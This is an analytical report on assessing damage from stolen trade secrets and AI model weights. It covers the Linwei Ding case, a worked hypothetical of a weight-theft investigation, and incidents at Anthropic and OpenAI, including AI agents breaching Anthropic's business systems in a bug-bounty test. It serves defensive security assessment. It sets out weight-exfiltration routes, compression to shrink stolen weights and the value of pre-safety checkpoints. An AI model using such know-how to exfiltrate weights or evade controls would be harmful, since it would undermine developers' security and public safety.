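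In the battery case, the intended loss depends on what the engineer planned to do with the files. If he meant to give the rival a six-month head start, the intended loss would be the profit he expected the owner to lose, or $30 million. If he copied the files to remind himself of his own work, it might be close to zero. If he planned to destroy the process's value by publishing it, the intended loss could approach the full $200 million. The files are the same in all three cases, so a prosecutor has to find evidence of the plan.

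The most prominent recent prosecution over AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A later indictment put the number at more than 1,000 unique files. While he was uploading files, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

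Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used" the files, "never transferred them" and "never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That argument might have defeated a civil claim for lost profits. It matters less in a criminal case, because the offence of stealing trade secrets covers copying them with the intention of benefiting someone other than the owner, whether or not anyone then benefits.

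In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

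On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing.

Restitution repays a victim's proven losses, and Google kept its chips, software and customers, so the $190,000 does not measure the value of its technology. The length of the sentence is also a poor guide to that value, because a judge also weighs the defendant's intentions, character and conduct. Someone who steals very valuable files but never manages to exploit them can reasonably receive a short sentence.

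### Why a court and a security assessor reach different figures

Suppose the battery company's evidence suggests a 40 per cent chance that the rival used its files, and damages for that use would be $60 million. A civil court should award nothing for the use, because it requires proof that use was more likely than not. An assessor who weights the loss by its probability would put it at $24 million. If new evidence raised the chance to 60 per cent, the court could award the full $60 million, while the assessor's figure would rise only to $36 million. On either set of evidence, a criminal jury should not find that the rival used the files.

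| Decision | How sure the decision-maker has to be |
|---|---|
| Letting a civil case proceed | The alleged facts would make the claim plausible |
| Awarding damages | More likely than not |
| Convicting | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Setting the loss at sentencing | Usually more likely than not, with a reasonable estimate of the amount |
| Planning a security response | No fixed level. It depends on the costs of acting and of waiting |

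A court may therefore award nothing even if it thinks the theft had a 40 per cent chance of doing serious harm. It may also award large damages despite considerable doubt about whether the secret was used.

A civil court and a security assessor also count different things. The court decides what one party owes another, so it considers lost sales, the taker's gains and the price of a licence. Suppose the stolen coating process would let a foreign navy build quieter submarines. The company has lost no sales, because the navy was never going to buy its batteries. The harm falls on sailors who aren't parties to the lawsuit, and a security assessor would count that harm and might rate it as grave. If the same files went to a domestic maker of electric scooters, the company could lose $30 million in profits with no effect on national security. Whether a listed company must tell its investors is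 a separate question.

A court can also reduce the harm it is measuring by ordering the defendant to stop using the secrets. The injunction against Syntel was one of the main reasons TriZetto lost its $285 million award. An assessor can't assume that a foreign intelligence service would obey such an order, and so has to include future use that a court might leave out.

Governments can act on a theft before the courts agree about it. By October 2026, the State Department had imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Less than two months earlier, a judge had ruled that prosecutors had not proved Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The decisions are compatible because officials can impose sanctions to limit a future risk without convincing a jury that he was a spy.

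## Assessing a suspected loss of frontier model weights

A developer that suspects its model weights were stolen has to act within days, usually with incomplete logs. A hypothetical case shows how the methods described earlier can be combined and where they stop working.

On Monday 11 January 2027, an AI developer's monitoring system flags a storage contractor's account on a backup server. Somebody has been using the contractor's stolen password since at least 12 December, 30 days earlier. The server can read the folder that holds the company's newest model, and it has a maintenance link to the contractor's network. The company limits that link to 2 megabits per second but has never logged its traffic. Staff cut off the account that afternoon, and the company sets up an assessment team.

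### What the intruder could reach

The team starts by listing everything the stolen account could open.

| Item | Size | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model (a trillion weights at one byte each) | 1 terabyte | Run the model that customers pay for |
| An earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during training, from before safety training | 1 terabyte | Run a model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests |
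| Weights of a smaller model | 0.1 terabytes | Run a weaker model on cheaper hardware |
| Training code and notes on experiments | 2 gigabytes | Train better models and avoid the company's failed experiments |
| Training data | 40 terabytes | Train other models on it |
| Passwords and access keys | Under 1 megabyte | Enter other systems, some with further copies of the weights |

Staff could easily forget a checkpoint saved before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, because nobody uses it. But losing that checkpoint might be worse than losing the finished model, since a thief who wanted the finished model to help with a cyberattack might first have to train away its refusals.

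If one of the passwords opens a partner's server, everything on that server belongs in the inventory too, unless the team can show that the intruder never used the password. OPM had no complete list of its own servers, so its investigators couldn't do this properly. An AI developer should find this easier if it keeps a register of every copy of its weights.

Notes on training methods are harder to track than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that this kind of knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that few people or systems have all of it. Compartments also help an assessor, because they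 reduce the most that one intruder could have taken. The company in this example kept its notes on the same server as its weights, so both were within reach.

### How much could have left

The unlogged link could carry 2 million bits per second, so over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) it could have carried at most about 0.65 terabytes.

| Item | Time to send at full speed | Could it have left in 30 days? |
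|---|---|---|
| Complete newest model | 46 days | No |
| The same model compressed to half its size | 23 days | Yes |
| Smaller model | 5 days | Yes |
| Code and notes | About 2 hours | Yes |
| Passwords and keys | Seconds | Yes |
| Training data | 5 years | Less than 2 per cent of it |

This calculation doesn't depend on how the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that AI models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network. Strict limits on outgoing data can also block answers to customers, so the paper proposes that the most capable models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer.

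The bound rules out an uncompressed copy of the newest model, but a half-size copy may be nearly as useful. Companies often compress models at least this much to make them cheaper to run. A thief may be able to compress them further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that models can remain usable after far heavier compression than companies normally use, if the thief is willing to repair them afterwards. Most of the paper's tests were on small models, so it is unclear how well this works on one with a trillion weights. Still, the team should not assume that half size is the smallest usable copy.

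The bound also depends on three facts that the team has to check:

- **The start date.** If the intruder arrived 17 days before the earliest trace, a complete copy could have left. OPM's start date moved back by 16 months.
- **The speed limit.** The intruder may have been able to change the setting. The contractor's internet provider may have billing records that show how much data the link carried.
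- **The other links.** The company logs them, but a record of total volume reveals little about a link that sends customers hundreds of terabytes a month. The team needs records of which machines sent the data and where it went.

### Routes that the calculation misses

A network limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying the weights out of the building. Brown and colleagues excluded this from their analysis by assuming the thief could not plug in a USB drive. The assessment team can't assume that, so it counts the company's portable drives, checks which machines recorded a new device, and compares door records with staff schedules. It also looks for retired disks that nobody wiped.

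Partners may have copies too. A cloud company that runs the model for its own customers needs the weights on its machines, and the developer can't search those machines itself. The team should ask each partner whether it found anything, which records it searched, and what dates it covered.

For a fuller list of routes, the team can use an older RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 after an interim version in 2023. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive was a co-author, the study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. It also estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security.

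Nevo and colleagues wrote for developers planning their defences, but the 38 attacks they list also make a good checklist after an intrusion. For each one, the team can note whether its records would show the attack and whether anybody has checked them. The estimates of what each kind of attacker can do are out of date because they predate AI agents like the ones that got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. A poorly funded attacker may now be able to do more than they estimated.

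RAND's 2026 study extends the same approach to training methods, with 44 attacks and another five security levels. RAND suggests that most leading developers may already use many of the measures in the lower levels. A company's security level can affect the prior probability of theft, but neither study can show whether a particular theft happened, so the team still needs evidence from the intrusion itself.

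### How likely a theft is after the search

Before searching for evidence of theft, the team estimates a 20 per cent probability that somebody took a usable copy of the newest model. The intruder opened the model's folder twice but spent most of the time in billing files. The team searches the company's logs, the contractor's records and the files left on the server. It estimates that this search would detect 60 per cent of thefts, and it finds no evidence of one.

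In 100 such cases we would expect 20 thefts. The search would detect 12 of them and find nothing in the other 88 cases, 8 of which would be thefts. If the search finds nothing, the probability of theft is therefore 8 in 88, or about 9 per cent.

Breaking down the 20 thefts by route shows where to search next. Suppose 16 would go through the network and 4 through drives or partners.

| Route | Expected thefts in 100 cases | Caught by the search | Still possible |
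|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Drives, partners and other routes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Half of the remaining probability comes from routes the team has not searched. If an audit of drives and partners would catch three of those four thefts and also finds nothing, the probability falls to 5 in 85, or about 6 per cent. Searching the same network logs again would probably lower it less.

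The 60 per cent is the weakest number here, but the team can partly test it by having colleagues copy a harmless file of the same size through several routes, without telling the people who read the logs. The test is imperfect because the colleagues may be less careful than a real intruder.

The prior of 20 per cent is also a judgement. With a prior of 10 per cent, the same search would leave a probability of about 4 per cent, and with a prior of 40 per cent it would leave 21 per cent. Using the intelligence agencies' scale, the team can write: "It is very unlikely that the intruder took a usable copy of the newest model. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have no logs for the maintenance link."

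This estimate covers only one item in the inventory. An intruder could have copied the passwords out in seconds, and the search was much less likely to detect that, so the team should treat them as stolen.

### Months of lead and the misuse they allow

The harm is better measured by how much sooner the thief can do something harmful than by the cost of training the weights. The thief gains the months between the day the stolen copy starts working and the day they would have had an equally strong model anyway. Training cost is a poor measure because the company still has the weights.

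If a rival's own model is three months behind the stolen one and the rival needs a month to get the copy running, it gains two months. A spy agency that relies on open-weight models (ones whose developers publish the weights) might be nine months behind and, with the same setup time, gain eight.

Recent estimates of these gaps are rough. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as its Mythos models within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without similar safeguards, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). This was a developer's forecast about its rivals, and it didn't distinguish open-weight models from private ones. It also goes out of date, so if a Mythos-class model were stolen in January 2027, less than five months of the forecast period would remain.

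PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at 6 to 12 months. At that rate, between a third and three-fifths of a lead would remain after nine months. PitchBook also wrote that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek were narrowing the gap. But models with similar scores can differ at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software, so the team should compare models on the tasks that worry it most.

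Computing power affects how much a thief can do with those months. If each running copy needs eight chips, 800 chips can run 100 copies, enough for a criminal group to attack many companies. With 80,000 chips, a rival could run 10,000 copies and use them to speed up its own research.

The team can combine these factors as follows:

*harm = months gained × (value of a month of lead + cost of a month of misuse)*

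Suppose that if the thief has 800 chips, a month of lead is worth $10 million and misuse costs $20 million a month. If it has 80,000 chips, those figures rise to $200 million and $100 million.

| The thief's current models | Harm with 800 chips | Harm with 80,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Three months behind (gains two months) | $60 million | $600 million |
| Nine months behind (gains eight months) | $240 million | $2.4 billion |

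The largest figure is 40 times the smallest. The search only about halved the probability of theft, so identifying the intruder may improve the estimate of expected harm more than searching the logs again.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It uses one gap for both lead and misuse, but the two gaps can differ. A criminal might already pay for an equally strong model through its developer's website, where safeguards limit what it will do. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists safeguards such as automatic filters, later review of conversations and access controls. A thief with a private copy avoids all of them. For misuse, the team should therefore compare the stolen model with the best one the thief could run without such controls, which will often be an open-weight model.

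The formula also assumes that the gain ends when the thief would have caught up on its own. But a thief that uses the stolen model to improve its own research could benefit for much longer. The team should show this as a separate, higher estimate, because nobody can yet say how large the effect would be.

### What the company should do

The team doesn't know who the intruder was, so it plans for the most harmful thief in the table. Of the $2.4 billion in harm, $800 million would come from misuse. The team uses the expected-cost rule to work out how likely a theft must be to justify each action.

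| Action | Cost | Saving if there was a theft | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every password and key the account could read | $1 million | $200 million, by preventing a second theft | 0.5 per cent |
| Close the unlogged link and audit drives and partners | $4 million | $100 million, by finding and closing other routes | 4 per cent |
| Warn the government and software makers, and help them fix flaws the model could exploit | $20 million | $400 million, half the cost of misuse | 5 per cent |
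| Delay the next model for three months to rebuild the storage system | $600 million | $900 million, by protecting the next model | 67 per cent |
| Stop selling the stolen model | $500 million | Nothing | Never |

At 9 per cent, the company should take the first three actions. If the thief turned out to be a criminal group with 800 chips, the warning would save much less and might not be worth $20 million. The company can still choose to give it, since most of the people it protects are outsiders.

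Taking the model off sale would have no effect on any stolen copy. It would make sense only if the intruder might have altered the model, for instance by adding a hidden instruction. The team can check for changes by comparing the model with a copy the intruder couldn't reach.

The company may find cheaper ways to protect the next model than a three-month delay. It could store the weights behind a link that carries only a few gigabytes a day, and add a hidden mark to them so that it can recognise a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested three defences and found this kind of marking cheap and effective.

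Deadlines for notifying regulators run separately, and the company can't wait to meet them until it is sure of the 9 per cent.

### What would reopen the assessment

The team records which findings would change its conclusion, so that nobody has to reargue the whole case when new evidence arrives.

| Date or finding | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2027 | Collects the partners' replies and updates the probability |
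| A trace of the intruder from 25 November or earlier | Recalculates the bound, because a complete copy could have left |
| Billing records showing that the link carried half a terabyte more than usual | Raises the probability sharply and reconsiders every action |
| A missing drive, or a copy that a partner can't account for | Investigates that route first |
| A public model that matches the weights in a provenance test | Treats the theft as established and looks for the route |
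| A new open-weight model as strong as the stolen one | Lowers the estimate of future misuse, perhaps to zero |
| 11 July 2027 | Reviews the case even if nothing has happened |

A single finding in the billing records could change the decision. Suppose such a jump in traffic is 50 times as likely if the weights were stolen as if they were not. The odds of theft would then rise from 1:10 to 5:1, a probability of 83 per cent, and delaying the next model would be worthwhile.

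The release of an equally strong open-weight model would make it less urgent to find out whether the theft happened, though it would not be evidence either way. At some point the company can reasonably stop paying for the investigation without an answer, but it should keep the logs in case a later theft follows the same route.

### Where the older methods fail

Officials have often limited a loss by replacing what the adversary had taken, as they did with the EP-3's cipher keys. Replacing stolen weights doesn't limit the loss, because the old model will keep working for anyone who has it even if the company trains a new one. Of the items in the inventory, replacement helps only with the passwords and access keys that the intruder could read.

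Counting stolen files is also a poor way to measure the loss. Investigators could sort Snowden's documents into tiers because each document revealed something on its own. Half of an uncompressed copy of a model's weights may be almost useless. One complete copy may be the whole loss, and a second would add little harm unless it went to a different thief. The team should report the probability that the intruder took a usable copy, rather than a percentage of the model such as "up to 65 per cent".

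Exposing an intelligence agent's name can cause harm for decades, but a stolen model loses value as other models catch up. If the theft gives the thief an eight-month advantage, and the company discovers it five months after the thief starts using the copy, only three months of harm can still be prevented. An assessment that took as long as the CIA's study of Jonathan Pollard might be accurate but come too late to affect any decision about the model. The team should give its first estimate within days, even if the range is wide.

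### Anthropic and the Cathedral test

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to say what a security incident meant for their model weights. The first incident was a test in which Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems under a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws. The agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

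Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Saying that Cathedral never reached them is a stronger claim than saying it didn't copy them. Cathedral's list of what its agents reached, as Chowdhary reports it, doesn't include weights either.

Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside products, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng that draws on a *Washington Post* report. This is some evidence that Anthropic's main defences worked, though only against one attacker for a few days. Anthropic turned off the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

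To support its claim about the weights, Anthropic would need complete access records for the systems that store them and a map showing that nothing in the business systems, including any password in a Slack message, gave access to that storage. Anthropic can't rely only on Cathedral's account, because it accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its actions. That accusation suggests that Anthropic has its own records, which is reassuring if they are complete.

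Anthropic also told the *Post* that it had "no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. The monitoring could therefore catch part of one intrusion, but an earlier intruder could have been quieter, and the flaws may have existed for months. The strength of Anthropic's claim depends on how far back it and its suppliers have logs, which the published statements don't cover.

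An unnamed American official told the *Post* that if a new start-up could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". This is a reason to raise the prior probability of an earlier intrusion, but it isn't evidence that one took place. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the newspaper's request. He thought it had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he called the risk common, Ifeng reported. Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated what the flaws meant for national security.

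Even if no weights were in danger, the Slack messages may have been valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a few lines of code or a short exchange can reveal a training method. A full damage assessment would require going through the messages that Cathedral could read and working out what a rival would have learned from them.

### OpenAI and the hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement.

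OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). This is more cautious than Anthropic's statement, since it covers only one person and OpenAI could revise it later without having been wrong.

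The word "inappropriately" makes the statement harder to check. An engineer may have good reasons to open sensitive files, so his access records could look normal even if he had copied something. Investigators would have to compare what he has opened since he joined in July 2025 with what his work required. They would also need to search his devices and check whether files left the network. "No indications" is fairly strong evidence if OpenAI has done all this, but much weaker if it has only checked for security alerts.

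The statement also leaves out what the recorder was for. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI believed somebody had installed it around 28 September, and that its contents were encrypted. If OpenAI can't decrypt them, it can set an upper bound on what was recorded by listing every meeting in the room over those two days. Staff would have to recall what they discussed, much as the EP-3's crew had to remember what was on their aircraft.

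A list covering only two days of meetings may be too short. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed, and other cameras had shown the engineer nearby about half a dozen times in September. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) adds that OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices elsewhere in the building. An earlier recorder could have been placed and removed without anyone noticing, so the assessor should extend the list back to his first unexplained visit.

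There is also some evidence that the recording never reached anybody. Prosecutors allege that the engineer returned to the room on 5 October, five days after OpenAI had found the device, and appeared to look behind the television. If he was looking for the recorder, he probably hadn't collected its contents. In that case, the meetings were recorded but nobody obtained the recording, as long as the device only stored sound. If it could also transmit, somebody may have heard the meetings as they happened. Examining the hardware should show whether it could transmit, even if the recording itself stays encrypted.

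The two companies' statements would be easier to judge if each came with a description of the search behind it.

| Statement | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "The intruder never reached the weights" | Complete access records for the weights, and proof that no password or connection led there from the systems the intruder entered |
| "We have no indications that this employee took the weights" | A comparison of his access with his duties, a search of his devices, and the dates and systems that the search covered |
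| "Nobody else used these flaws" | The suppliers' logs for the whole time the flaws existed, and an estimate of how often a search of them would detect an intruder |
| "No copy of the weights left the company" | Records of outgoing data on every link, a count of drives, and an account of every partner's copy |
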